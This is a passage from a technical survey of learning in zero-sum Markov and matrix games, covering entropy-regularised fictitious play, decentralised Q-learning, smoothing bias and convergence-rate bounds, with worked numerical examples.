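In a Markov game, each state's table includes the values of the states that may follow. Those values depend on how both players will behave later, so the tables change as the players learn. Robinson's theorem and the decay argument both assume a fixed table.

Treating the whole game as one large matrix game doesn't get around this. Baudin and Laraki (2022) point out in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* that a player's discounted payoff is not concave in its own strategy when that strategy fixes one mixture per state. The algorithms in the papers discussed here instead learn the values separately from the strategies, in most cases on a slower timescale. If the values barely change, the players have time to settle near an equilibrium of each state's current table. The slow update then replaces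 each state's value with roughly the value of its table, which is one round of minimax value iteration and shrinks the errors in the values by the factor γ.

David Leslie, Steven Perkins and Zibo Xu published a continuous-time rule of this kind in 2020. According to Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, each player moves towards an exact best response in the current table, and both use the same estimate of each state's value, a slow running average of the payoffs in its table. The players must know the game and see each other's mixed strategies. They must also coordinate by sharing the value estimate, which independent learners don't do.

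### Value estimates that do not add up to zero

When each player keeps its own value estimates, the tables are no longer exactly zero-sum, because the immediate payoffs still cancel but the estimated future payoffs may not. If v₁(s) and v₂(s) are the two players' estimates for state s, the two payoffs in a table entry add up to γ times the expected v₁ + v₂ at the next state.

Different starting values can make the sum of the players' values nonzero, but learning also does this. Suppose the table for some state is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, player 1 has played heads 60% of the time and player 2 half the time, and each player values the state at the payoff of a best response to the opponent's record. Player 1's value is then 0 and player 2's is 0.2. Their sum is the Nash gap of the players' frequencies, so it is positive whenever those frequencies are not an equilibrium.

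The error matters because the decay argument relied on the cross term cancelling exactly. In a table that isn't zero-sum, part of that term remains and can push the players away from equilibrium.

Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar proved that the error shrinks to zero when players see each other's actions and use exact best responses. If the players' value estimates sum to at most δ in every state, every table entry is within γδ of zero-sum. Once the players have settled in each table, their values for it sum to at most about γδ. The slow update moves the estimates towards those values, and repeating this drives the sums to zero. The discount factor therefore shrinks the mismatch just as it shrinks errors in minimax value iteration.

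Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, achieved this with payoff-based learning. For every state, each player keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a value estimate v(s). In each round, the player does the following:

- It plays the softmax of q(s, ·) in the current state s, and observes its payoff r and the next state s′.
- It moves q(s, a) for the action it played towards r + γ v(s′), dividing the step by that action's probability as in individual Q-learning.
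- It moves v(s) towards the average of q(s, ·) under its own strategy, with a smaller step.

In their simulations, the step size after c visits to a state is 1/c^0.9 for q and 1/c for v. Here the strategy changes on the fast timescale because it is a direct function of q, and only the values v change slowly.

Because the players see neither the table nor the opponent's moves, a player's estimates may not match the true payoffs against any strategy the opponent could play. The supplementary materials to *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* contain the proof that this mismatch dies out, and a version of the decay argument for tables that aren't zero-sum. In this version, the sum of the two players' log-sum-exps replaces the regularised gap. Its excess over a floor shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t), and the floor depends on the temperature and on how far the table is from zero-sum.

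With a temperature above zero, the players' value estimates need not sum to zero. Each round multiplies the largest sum by about γ and adds at most 2τ log A, so the sum can settle as high as 2τ log A/(1 − γ). With ten actions, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.46, while the values themselves can be as large as 10.

Baudin and Laraki avoid the mismatch with a rule in which players observe each other's actions, track how often each action is played in each state, and play smoothed best responses to those frequencies. The value estimates include the smoothing bonus, and each player's payoff contains its own bonus minus the opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum. If the players start from opposite values and know the payoffs, they apply the same update to the same history, so their estimates remain exact opposites without any communication. In a second version, players estimate the payoffs and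 transition probabilities from noisy observations. Unlike decentralised Q-learning, both versions require players to start from opposite values and observe the opponent's actions.

### Lowering the temperature or living with the bias

Sayin and colleagues proved two results about the limit. If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge to the exact Nash values, and the time-averaged strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. If it stops at some τ above zero, the error in the value estimates is eventually at most

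2τ log A × (3 − γ)/(1 − γ)²

For the averaged strategies, the bound on what a player could gain by switching grows with the cube of the effective horizon. These worst-case bounds come from applying several inequalities in sequence, and they give little information about long games. With ten actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the bound on the value error is 9.7, while no value can exceed 10.

Lowering the temperature to zero seems the better choice, but the schedule that the proof allows is extremely slow. After c visits to a state, the temperature in their example satisfies

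1/τ = 1/(starting temperature) + κ(1 − γ) ln(c)/4

where κ depends on the step sizes and is always below 1. The reason is the division by action probabilities. With estimates between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), the least likely action can have a probability as low as exp(−2/((1 − γ)τ))/A. The noise in the enlarged steps averages out only if the sum of their squares is finite, which prevents 1/τ from growing faster than the logarithm of c.

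At γ = 0.9, cutting the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 on this schedule takes more than 10^173 visits to each state. Even with a single state and γ = 0, so that future payoffs don't count, it takes more than 10^17. The guarantee of exact convergence is true, but convergence is so slow that in practice the starting temperature, which the players can choose freely, determines the bias.

Sayin and colleagues tested both versions on random games with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, and averaged 20 runs. In the version with a vanishing temperature, the temperature started at 0.07, and the estimates converged to the Nash values. On that schedule the temperature would still be 0.066 after a million visits to a state, so the experiment is better evidence about a small fixed temperature than about a vanishing one. In the other version, the temperature dropped quickly from 45,000 to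 a floor of 0.0002, where their bound on the value error is about 0.007. The high starting temperature made the players explore almost uniformly for the first few thousand visits to each state.

Letting the temperature fall to zero also requires a stronger assumption about the game, that players return to every state whatever they do. If the temperature has a positive floor, every action keeps some minimum probability, so it is enough that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

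Baudin and Laraki keep the temperature fixed. Their rule converges to a regularised equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of the Markov game in which every payoff includes the smoothing bonus. In zero-sum games it converges only approximately, with an error proportional to the speed of the value updates relative to the strategy updates. Players can reduce this error by slowing the value updates over time, but the smoothing bias is permanent. The fixed temperature keeps the players exploring, so no step size has to compensate for a vanishing probability. Baudin and Laraki leave a version with a falling temperature as an open problem.

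Because the provable schedule is so slow, both approaches leave players with a bias that depends on the temperature chosen at the start. Accepting the regularised equilibrium makes this bias explicit and gives the learning process a single well-defined set of values to converge to.

None of these results gives the number of plays the players need. The proofs show that the random process eventually follows the differential equation, but not when. Baudin and Laraki describe the rate as an open problem even for smooth fictitious play in a single repeated game. In January 2024, *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* still listed the convergence rate of decentralised Q-learning as an open question. In July 2024, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* gave a polynomial bound for payoff-based learning in matrix games without added exploration.

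## Entropy bonuses in sequential decisions, 2017 to 2024

Baudin and Laraki's rule settles at the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include the smoothing bonus. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how a player can learn from its payoffs to act over many steps, had already been adding the same bonus to problems with a single decision-maker. With the bonus in the objective, the softmax is the exact solution of a slightly altered problem, and the bias comes from the difference between that problem and the original. This difference is much easier to bound than the error of a random learning process.

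### One decision-maker

A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one player. In the entropy-regularised version, the player receives a bonus at every step, equal to τ times the entropy of its strategy in the current state, and maximises the expected discounted total of payoffs and bonuses. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that this is an ordinary decision problem with altered payoffs.

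People usually add the bonus to encourage exploration. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of A3C, a 2016 deep-learning algorithm that penalises strategies with low entropy. The bonus also makes the optimal strategy unique, whereas an ordinary decision problem can have many optimal strategies (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

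Soft value iteration solves the regularised problem. It starts from any guess v(s) of what each state is worth and repeats two steps:

q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × (expected v at the next state)

v(s) ← τ log(sum of exp(q(s, a)/τ) over all actions a)

In the second step, ordinary value iteration would set v(s) to the largest q(s, a) instead of the log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so each round still shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives the same factor for a family of bonuses. Once the values converge, the optimal strategy is the softmax of q(s, ·) in each state.

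Instead of adding an entropy bonus, some papers penalize the player for departing from a baseline strategy. Neu, Jonsson and Gómez (2017) do this in *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes*, and *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it for discounted payoffs. If every state has A actions and the baseline gives them equal probability, the penalty is τ log A minus the entropy bonus, so the penalty and the bonus lead to the same solution.

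### What the bonus costs

The bonus at step t is worth at most γ^t τ log A. Adding up all the steps gives at most

τ log A/(1 − γ)

For any strategy, the regularised total exceeds the ordinary total by between zero and τ log A/(1 − γ). The same bounds hold for the best achievable totals, so the bonus raises the value of each state by at most that amount.

The loss from playing the regularised optimum follows from the argument used earlier for one softmax decision. The regularised optimum has the highest total of payoffs and bonuses, so

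(its payoffs) + (its bonuses) ≥ (payoffs of the ordinary optimum)

The policy's loss is therefore at most its total discounted entropy bonus, which is again no more than τ log A/(1 − γ). With ten actions and τ = 0.1, this bound is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 23 at γ = 0.99.

The actual loss can come close to this bound, because the bonus affects where the player goes as well as what it does there. Suppose the player has ten actions at every step, and its first move leads to one of two rooms, where it stays forever. The first move gives no reward, and five of its actions lead to each room. In the strict room, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give −1. In the easy room, all ten actions give 0.8.

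At γ = 0.9, going to the easy room lowers the player's total payoff by 1.8, but there the player can mix evenly over ten actions and earn a bonus of τ log 10 at every step. At τ = 0.1 this bonus is 0.23, which exceeds the 0.2 per-step difference in payoff. Under the regularised optimum, the player goes to the easy room 94% of the time.

| τ | Chance of choosing the easy room | Loss in total payoff | Bound |
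|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99.99% | 1.80 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 1.69 | 2.30 |
| 0.08 | 14% | 0.26 | 1.84 |
| 0.06 | 0.009% | 0.0002 | 1.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.00002% | 0.0000004 | 1.15 |

The bonus equals the payoff difference at τ ≈ 0.087. Above that temperature the player mostly picks the wrong room, and below it the loss shrinks far faster than the bound as τ falls.

Regularisation introduces this bias, but it can make the problem much easier to solve. Grill and colleagues designed a planner that estimates the value of one state by calling a simulator. At a fixed temperature, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ calls to reach an accuracy of ε, however many states there are. The guarantee they compare with for the ordinary value is of order (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), which grows faster than any power of 1/ε. Their planner needs fewer calls because the log-sum-exp is smooth. It is almost linear close to an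 estimate, so rough estimates of the action values are enough for an accurate state value.

The planner gives no such saving when the goal is the ordinary value. Its fast phase starts only when the required accuracy ε is below τ(1 − √γ)/A. To guarantee that the bonus shifts the value by at most ε, τ must be at most (1 − γ)ε/log A. The threshold is then below ε, so the fast phase never starts.

### The regularised Markov game

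*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) extended the entropy bonus to zero-sum Markov games. At every step, player 1 receives the ordinary payoff plus τ times the entropy of its own strategy, minus τ times the entropy of player 2's strategy. Player 2 receives the negative of this amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

Subtracting the opponent's bonus doesn't affect anyone's choices in a one-move game, but it can in a Markov game, because a player's actions influence which state comes next. Each player has a reason to steer towards states where the opponent has one clearly best action and mixes little.

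A soft version of minimax value iteration solves this game. For each state, it builds the usual table of immediate payoffs plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The state's new value is the value of that table when both players receive their entropy bonuses. The errors shrink by a factor of γ per round, as before. For every τ above zero, the game has one set of values and one logit equilibrium, in which the players use the logit equilibrium of each state's table.

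Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, bound the distance between this equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. The two players' current payoffs cancel, so the Nash gap is just the sum of what each could earn with an exact best response. For player 1,

(best total payoff) ≤ (best regularised total) + (player 2's discounted bonuses)

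This holds because the regularised total adds player 1's bonuses, which are never negative, and subtracts player 2's. Player 2's bonuses add up to at most τ log A2/(1 − γ), where A2 is player 2's number of actions and A1 is player 1's. The same inequality holds with the players swapped. Adding the two gives

Nash gap ≤ regularised Nash gap + τ(log A1 + log A2)/(1 − γ)

At the logit equilibrium the regularised gap is zero, so the smoothing bias is at most the last term, which is the one-move bound multiplied by the effective horizon.

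With ten actions each, τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.46. The bonuses change the value of each state by at most 0.23. At the same settings, the bound on the value error of decentralised Q-learning, which leaves the bonus out of its values, is 9.7, because that bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. These bounds are worst cases, and including the bonus doesn't help in every problem. In the example with two rooms, a player who applied the softmax to values without the bonus would almost never choose the easy room at τ = 0.1.

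The bound also gives a temperature for any target ε. Half of ε goes to the bias and half to the remaining regularised gap, so it is enough to set

τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2(log A1 + log A2))

For ε = 0.1 and ten actions each, this is about 0.0011 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00011 at γ = 0.99.

### Repeating one game

A game with a single state shows where the horizon factor comes from. The players repeat the earlier game forever with discount factor γ, and in each round player 1 earns 1 if both choose their first action, 1/3 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise.

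The value of continuing doesn't depend on what the players do. It adds the same constant to every entry of the table, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The logit equilibrium is therefore the same as in the one-move game, and a player who switches to the exact best response gains the one-move amount at every step. At τ = 0.1 the one-move gap is 0.049, so at γ = 0.9 the Nash gap is 0.049 × 10 ≈ 0.49, compared with a bound of 1.39. At γ = 0.99 the gap is 4.9.

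The maximum total grows by the same factor, from 1 in the one-move game to 10 and then 100, and the bias per step is still 0.049. Whether a longer game needs a lower temperature thus depends on whether the target limits the total gap or the gap per step. Keeping the total gap in this game below 0.1 requires a temperature of about 0.018 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.0018 at γ = 0.99. Keeping the gap per step below 0.01 requires only 0.018 at both.

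### Solving the regularised game

The inner part of Cen, Wei and Chi's method finds the logit equilibrium of one table. Let q(a) be what action a pays against the opponent's strategy. The basic step, with step size η, is

π(a) ← π(a)^(1 − ητ) × exp(η q(a))

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. This moves the logarithms of the probabilities a fraction ητ of the way towards those of the smoothed best response. With ητ = 1, the player jumps straight to it.

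Players who both take such steps can circle the equilibrium, as they did in matching pennies. They would stop circling if each could respond to the opponent's next strategy instead of the current one. Cen, Wei and Chi prove that the distance to the logit equilibrium, measured by relative entropy, would then shrink by the factor 1 − ητ at every step. Since neither player knows the other's next strategy, each first computes a provisional next strategy. Both then return to their old strategies and take the step again, using the payoffs against the opponent's provisional strategy.

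When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, this prediction is accurate enough to keep the factor 1 − ητ as long as η is at most 1/(τ + 2). Each step can therefore cover up to about τ/2 of the distance, whereas plain steps towards the smoothed best response had to stay below about 2τ² in matching pennies. At τ = 0.01, these limits are 0.005 and 0.0002.

With ten actions per player and a uniform start, the regularised gap is guaranteed to fall below 0.01 within about 190 iterations at τ = 0.1 and about 2,300 at τ = 0.01. Reducing the bias bound tenfold takes about twelve times as many iterations.

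For Markov games, Cen, Wei and Chi place this solver inside soft value iteration. The outer loop updates the tables, and the inner loop solves every state's table from a uniform start. The number of outer rounds is proportional to the effective horizon, ignoring logarithms. The inner loop also takes longer when the horizon is longer, because the table entries can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) and the step size has to shrink to match. The total is of order

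1/(τ(1 − γ)²)

iterations. Setting τ for a Nash gap of ε adds another factor of 1/((1 − γ)ε), so the count becomes 1/((1 − γ)³ε), again ignoring logarithms. For a fixed ε, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000. The number of states doesn't enter the count, although every iteration has to update all of them.

The method converged faster at higher temperatures on a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99. The test measured distance to the regularised game's solution, so it supports the claim about speed but doesn't measure the bias.

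The 2022 method removes the inner loop, so the players no longer have to agree on when to stop solving one set of tables and start the next. After each strategy update, the value of every state moves a fraction ητ of the way towards its current regularised payoff. Earlier learning rules also updated values slowly, but the proof for this method gives a convergence rate. The method needs more iterations, of order S/((1 − γ)⁵ε), where S is the number of states. Cen and colleagues compare this with an earlier single-loop guarantee, derived from a 2021 paper by Wei and co-authors, that grows with the 16th power of the effective horizon and with S⁵.

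The theorem requires a step size of at most (1 − γ)³/(32,000 S). With five states, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.0011, it guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor of e about every six trillion iterations. This step size covers the worst case, and larger ones may work in practice. The theorem therefore describes how the number of iterations scales, but it doesn't predict how long a particular game would take.

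Both methods also apply to games of fixed length H, where H replaces 1/(1 − γ) in the choice of temperature. The 2022 method needs about H³/ε iterations in these games. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same bonus for a network of more than two players whose payoffs add up to zero, and builds the logit equilibrium backwards from the last step.

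At every iteration, both methods give each player the exact expected payoff of every one of its actions against the opponent's current strategy, including the value of future play. Neither method is payoff-based, because a player in an actual game sees only one random payoff, for the action it took. The iteration counts therefore measure computation, and do not directly measure how many plays a learner would need. The 2022 method also requires each player to tell the other the entropy of its current strategy, since both bonuses enter the shared values. The 2022 paper lists this as an obstacle to a fully decentralised method.

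### An exponentially small error for one decision-maker

In the two-room example, lowering τ from 0.08 to 0.05 cut the loss from 0.26 to 0.0000004, while the bound fell only from 1.84 to 1.15. A short calculation shows that the same pattern holds in every decision problem with finitely many states and actions.

Let g be the total payoff that a player gives up by taking a suboptimal action once and playing optimally afterwards. Bonuses received from the next step onwards raise q(s, a) by between 0 and γτ log A/(1 − γ). At worst, the suboptimal action gets all of this increase and the best action none. The softmax then gives the suboptimal action a probability of at most

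A^(γ/(1 − γ)) × exp(−g/τ)

The first factor doesn't depend on the temperature, so the probability of each mistake, and with it the total loss, falls exponentially in 1/τ.

With ten actions and γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10⁹, and in the example the odds of choosing the easy room are exactly 10⁹ × exp(−1.8/τ). At γ = 0.99 the factor is 10⁹⁹, and if g = 1, the calculation gives no guarantee until τ is below about 0.0044. The effective horizon determines how low the temperature must be before the error begins to decline exponentially, but it no longer multiplies the error.

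Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the loss is exp(−Δ/τ), up to factors that grow only as a power of 1/τ, where Δ is the smallest g among suboptimal actions in all states. Their upper and lower bounds have the same exponent, so no better analysis can improve it.

Müller and Cayci's proof follows the regularised optimum as the temperature τ falls, treating t = 1/τ as time. In a problem with one state, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(t q(a)). Its rate of change is therefore its probability times its advantage, which is the action's payoff minus the current strategy's average payoff. They show that the same law holds in every state of a longer problem, with the advantage measured in total payoff. A suboptimal action's advantage approaches a limit of −Δ or lower, so its probability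 decays as exp(−Δt). At time t, the advantage differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/t. These differences add up to a multiple of log t, which accounts for the power of 1/τ.

The result changes the best temperature τ when the number of iterations is limited. Natural policy gradient, a standard method, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a step size times the action's advantage. With the bonus and a step size of η, its distance to the regularised optimum falls as exp(−ητk) over k iterations. Under the older bias bound, proportional to τ, the best choice of τ gives a total error of about log(k)/(ηk). If the bias is instead exp(−Δ/τ), choosing τ = √(Δ/(ηk)) makes both the optimisation error and the bias about exp(−√(Δηk)), which is far smaller for large k.

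The same paper proves that the method without the bonus has an even smaller error, about exp(−Δηk). A single decision-maker with exact information therefore doesn't need the bonus to converge quickly. The bonus's remaining benefits are exploration and smoothness when information is noisy.

### Why mixed equilibria are different

The exponential result depends on Δ staying the same as the temperature falls. Δ does stay the same in a decision problem, because the payoffs and transition probabilities are fixed. In a game, an action's payoff also depends on the opponent's strategy, which changes with the temperature.

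At a mixed equilibrium, g is zero for every action a player uses. As in the one-move game, a softmax player can then mix unevenly only if the opponent departs from equilibrium by an amount proportional to τ, and the player could exploit this departure. The Nash gap of the repeated game is therefore about 0.55τ/(1 − γ) for small τ. At γ = 0.9, the gap falls only from 0.49 to 0.055 when the temperature falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

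Applying Müller and Cayci's theorem to each player separately doesn't bound the Nash gap. If player 2 stayed at its equilibrium mixture, player 1 could play anything without losing payoff, so player 1's error in its own decision problem would be zero. But the Nash gap also includes what player 2 could gain from player 1's departure from equilibrium, which a single-player problem leaves out.

Müller and Cayci describe a decision problem as maximising a linear function over a region with flat sides and corners. The best points form a corner, an edge or a face, and a small entropy bonus barely moves the solution away from them. In a game, a fully mixed equilibrium lies in the interior, where each player's strategy is the one that makes the other indifferent. Even a small bonus changes these indifference conditions and moves the equilibrium in proportion to the bonus.

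The problem requires simultaneous moves. In a turn-based zero-sum game, only one player acts in each state, and there is always an equilibrium without mixing. The calculation for one decision-maker then still applies, with a larger constant. The two players' bonuses can push the values in opposite directions, which squares the first factor, but the Nash gap still falls exponentially in 1/τ.

For games with simultaneous moves, a bias proportional to τ also limits the speed of Cen, Wei and Chi's approach. Its iteration count is proportional to 1/τ, and τ has to be proportional to ε, so it needs on the order of 1/ε iterations even with exact payoffs.

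## The trade between bias, speed and variance in matrix games, 2023 to 2024

Cen, Wei and Chi's solver reaches equilibrium in about 1/ε iterations when the players receive exact expected payoffs. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that softmax players who each see only their own realised payoffs need on the order of 1/ε plays in a single matrix game, "up to a smoothing bias". In an extended version in 2024, they found that shrinking the bias as well takes a very large number of plays.

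### One play, step by step

Two players play the same zero-sum matrix game over and over. Each keeps a strategy π, which starts uniform, and a payoff estimate q(a) for each of its own actions, which starts at zero. In every round, each player does the following:

1. It moves its strategy a small step towards the softmax of its estimates: π ← π + β (softmax of q − π).
2. It samples an action a from π, plays it, and receives a payoff R.
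3. It updates the estimate for that action only: q(a) ← q(a) + α (R − q(a)).

In matching pennies with τ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.0002, the estimates are equal in round one, so the strategy stays at 50% heads. If the player shows heads and wins 1, its estimate for heads rises to 0.1 and the softmax of its estimates jumps to 73% heads, but the strategy it plays next moves only to 50.005%. The estimates reflect roughly the last 10 uses of each action, while the strategy averages over roughly the last 5,000 rounds. The first version of the paper calls the rule "doubly smoothed" because the softmax smooths the response to the estimates and the small step β smooths the changes in the strategy over time.

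The rule is close to the one Leslie and Collins published in 2003. They needed the ratio β/α to fall to zero over time, whereas Chen and colleagues keep it at a small constant c, which makes it possible to calculate a rate.

The payoff step α has to be larger than the strategy step β because outdated estimates make the players overshoot. Softmax players in matching pennies circle the equilibrium, and the circles shrink slowly. When players respond to what their opponent was doing some time ago, the circles shrink even more slowly, and with enough delay they grow. If one averages out the randomness and treats the softmax as linear near the equilibrium, the circles shrink only when β/α is below about τ²/2. At τ = 0.1, α therefore has to be at least about 200 times β.

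Both players run the same rule, without coordinating and at the same speed. The rule is also rational, Bowling and Veloso's 2001 term for rules that converge to a best response whenever the opponent's strategy converges. Against a fixed opponent the payoffs are fixed too, so the estimates converge to them and the strategy converges to the smoothed best response. A rule that computes a Nash equilibrium and plays it regardless of the opponent isn't rational.

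### What the bound contains

For constant step sizes that meet certain conditions, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected regularised Nash gap after K plays is at most

B (1 − β/4)^K + 8Lβ + 64α²/β

where B = 4 + 2τ log A + 2A, and L measures how sharply the regularised gap can curve. To bound the ordinary Nash gap, add the smoothing bias of at most 2τ log A that applies to every pair of strategies.

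The term with B is the transient, the remaining effect of the starting point. It falls by a factor of e about every 4/β plays, or every 20,000 plays in the example above.

The next two terms are noise. With β = cα, the last equals 64β/c², so both are proportional to the step size for a fixed ratio c. Halving both step sizes halves the noise and doubles the time the transient takes to disappear.

The bias doesn't depend on the step sizes. With ten actions and τ = 0.1, its bound is 0.46 no matter how small the steps are or how long the players continue.

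For a regularised gap of ε at a fixed temperature, the noise has to be about ε, so β has to be proportional to ε, and the transient then takes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) plays. Step sizes proportional to 1/k, where k is the round number, remove the logarithm, and the players don't have to know in advance when they will stop.

The 1/ε rate is consistent with the usual statistical rate, in which averages of random payoffs need about 1/ε² samples to reach an accuracy of ε, because the regularised gap is roughly quadratic near the logit equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that the gap is at least τ/2 times the squared distance between the players' strategies and the equilibrium ones, so bringing the strategies within a distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² plays. They also compare their result with a general lower bound of 1/ε² for payoff-based learning in a wider class of games. They attribute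 their faster rate to the simple structure of matrix games, where a player's average payoff is linear in its own strategy, so the player can tell directly from the estimates q which way to move.

The paper also uses simulations to show that the smoothing bias cannot, in general, be removed. In the earlier game with odds of one to three, for example, the bias remains because the logit equilibrium at τ = 0.1 has a Nash gap of 0.049, and smaller steps or longer play only bring the players closer to that equilibrium.

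### The least-played action

The 1/ε count omits a very large constant that depends on τ. This constant comes from the action that a player uses least.

The estimates are averages of zero and of payoffs between −1 and 1, so they stay in that range. Two actions' estimates therefore differ by at most 2, and the softmax gives every action a probability of at least

ℓ = 1/((A − 1) exp(2/τ) + 1)

The strategy is an average of such softmaxes and the uniform start, so it has the same floor. With two actions and τ = 0.1, this floor is about 2 in a billion.

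The proof follows two quantities from one play to the next. Let G be the expected regularised gap, and let E be the expected squared error of the payoff estimates, added up over both players' actions. Then

new G ≤ (1 − β/2) G + 4β (1/(τℓ²) + A²/τ³) E + 2Lβ²

new E ≤ (1 − ℓα/2) E + (β/4) G + 16α²

In the line for G, the factor (1 − β/2) is the decay that smoothed best responses produce in continuous time, with its rate halved to leave room for errors. The term with E accounts for wrong estimates, which move the strategies towards the wrong targets. The last term is the error from moving in discrete steps, with L = τ/ℓ + A²/τ.

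In the line for E, errors shrink at a rate of only ℓα/2 because a player may use some action in only a fraction ℓ of the rounds. The term with G appears because the opponent's strategy changes, which changes the payoffs the player is trying to estimate. The last term comes from the randomness of the payoffs.

Each quantity feeds the other, so neither line gives a bound by itself. Chen and colleagues add the two lines together. This works if the strategies move so slowly that the term with E in the first line is less than the amount by which E shrinks in the second, and that in turn requires

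β/α ≤ τℓ³/32

together with a weaker condition that has only one power of ℓ. One of the three powers comes from how rarely the player updates its estimate for the least-played action. The other two come from the entropy in the regularised gap, because the slope of the entropy changes very quickly when a probability is close to zero.

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of G and E shrinks by the factor 1 − β/4 with each play and gains noise of 2Lβ² + 16α². Dividing that noise by β/4 gives the two noise terms in the bound.

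The number of plays is proportional to 1/c², where c = β/α, and hence to 1/ℓ⁶, which is roughly exp(12/τ). For a game with two actions per player, the proof gives the following numbers.

| τ | Lowest possible probability ℓ | Bound on the bias | Plays that guarantee a regularised gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.69 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^(−9) | 0.14 | 8 × 10^62 |
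| 0.05 | 4 × 10^(−18) | 0.07 | 4 × 10^115 |

To reach a Nash gap of ε, players have to lower the temperature τ along with ε. Allowing half of ε for the bias gives τ = ε/(4 log A) and a floor of about exp(−8 log A/ε), so the number of plays in the guarantee is exponential in 1/ε. For ε = 0.1 and two actions, τ is 0.036 and the guarantee requires more than 10^150 plays.

### How much of this cost is real

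Numbers of that size reflect the worst case in the proof more than typical play. In matching pennies, both actions have a probability of about one half near the equilibrium, so the floor has no effect.

A rough calculation for that game treats the softmax as linear near the equilibrium and assumes that the estimates keep up with the strategies. Each payoff then works like one noisy observation of the opponent's coin. The softmax magnifies the noise by about 1/τ, and the strategy step averages it over about 1/β rounds. The regularised gap settles at about

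β/(2τ³)

At τ = 0.1, a strategy step of 0.00002 keeps the gap near 0.01. A few hundred thousand plays are enough to reach that gap from any starting point, compared with the 8 × 10^62 plays in the table's guarantee.

The calculation also shows a trade-off that does not depend on rare actions. Lowering τ reduces the bias in proportion to τ but raises the noise in proportion to 1/τ³, so the players have to take smaller steps and play for longer. If noise behaved this way in every game, keeping both the noise and the bias near ε would require τ proportional to ε, β proportional to ε⁴, and about 1/ε⁴ plays.

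The exponential factor would actually occur in the case described earlier, where an almost unused action becomes the best one while the player's estimate for it is out of date. The proof does not rule out this case, so it has to allow for it.

### Mixing in uniform play

The extended version removes the exponential by raising the floor directly. In step 1 of the rule, each player replaces the softmax of its estimates with

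(1 − w) × softmax + w × uniform

so that with probability w the target ignores the estimates altogether. Chen and colleagues set the weight w equal to the temperature τ. Every action then has a probability of at least τ/A, which is 0.05 for τ = 0.1 and two actions, instead of 2 in a billion.

Choosing w = τ also controls the entropy term. The curvature L contains τ/ℓ, which is at most A because ℓ is at least τ/A. The small weight τ on the entropy offsets its large slope near zero.

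The new bound on the expected Nash gap after K plays is

11A^(3/2) K(1 − β)^K/τ + 2Aα/τ + 32A^(3/2) α^(1/2)/τ^(3/2) + 40A³β/(ατ²) + 18Aτ

Two of these terms come from the payoff estimates, and it is possible to trace them. Once the estimates have settled, the proof bounds their squared error by

16α/ℓ + 24(βA/(αℓ))²

The part with 16α/ℓ is noise, which is larger for actions that the player rarely tries. The other part is lag, since the opponent's strategy moves by up to β per play while the estimates catch up only at rate αℓ. Taking square roots and substituting ℓ = τ/A gives an error of at most about 4(αA/τ)^(1/2) + 5βA²/(ατ). The proof then multiplies this by up to 8A/τ, because the softmax magnifies estimation errors by 1/τ, and this gives the third and fourth terms of the bound.

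### Where the eighth power comes from

If each of the five terms is at most ε/5, the Nash gap is at most ε. The parameters can then be set one at a time, working backwards from the last term.

- **Temperature.** The bias term 18Aτ requires τ = ε/(90A), so τ is proportional to ε.
- **Payoff step.** The noise term requires α^(1/2) to be at most about ετ^(3/2), so α has to be proportional to ε²τ³, which is ε⁵.
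- **Strategy step.** The lag term requires β/α to be proportional to ετ², which is ε³. Multiplying by α makes β proportional to ε⁸.
- **Number of plays.** The transient disappears after about 1/β plays, up to a logarithm, so K is proportional to 1/ε⁸.

The τ² in the condition on β/α also appeared in the calculation for matching pennies, where the circles around the equilibrium grew unless β/α was below about τ²/2. That much separation between the two step sizes is therefore necessary in at least one game. The condition has an extra factor of ε because the proof treats the whole lag as an error and adds it to the gap.

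With all constants included, the count is about

6 × 10^16 × A^11/ε⁸

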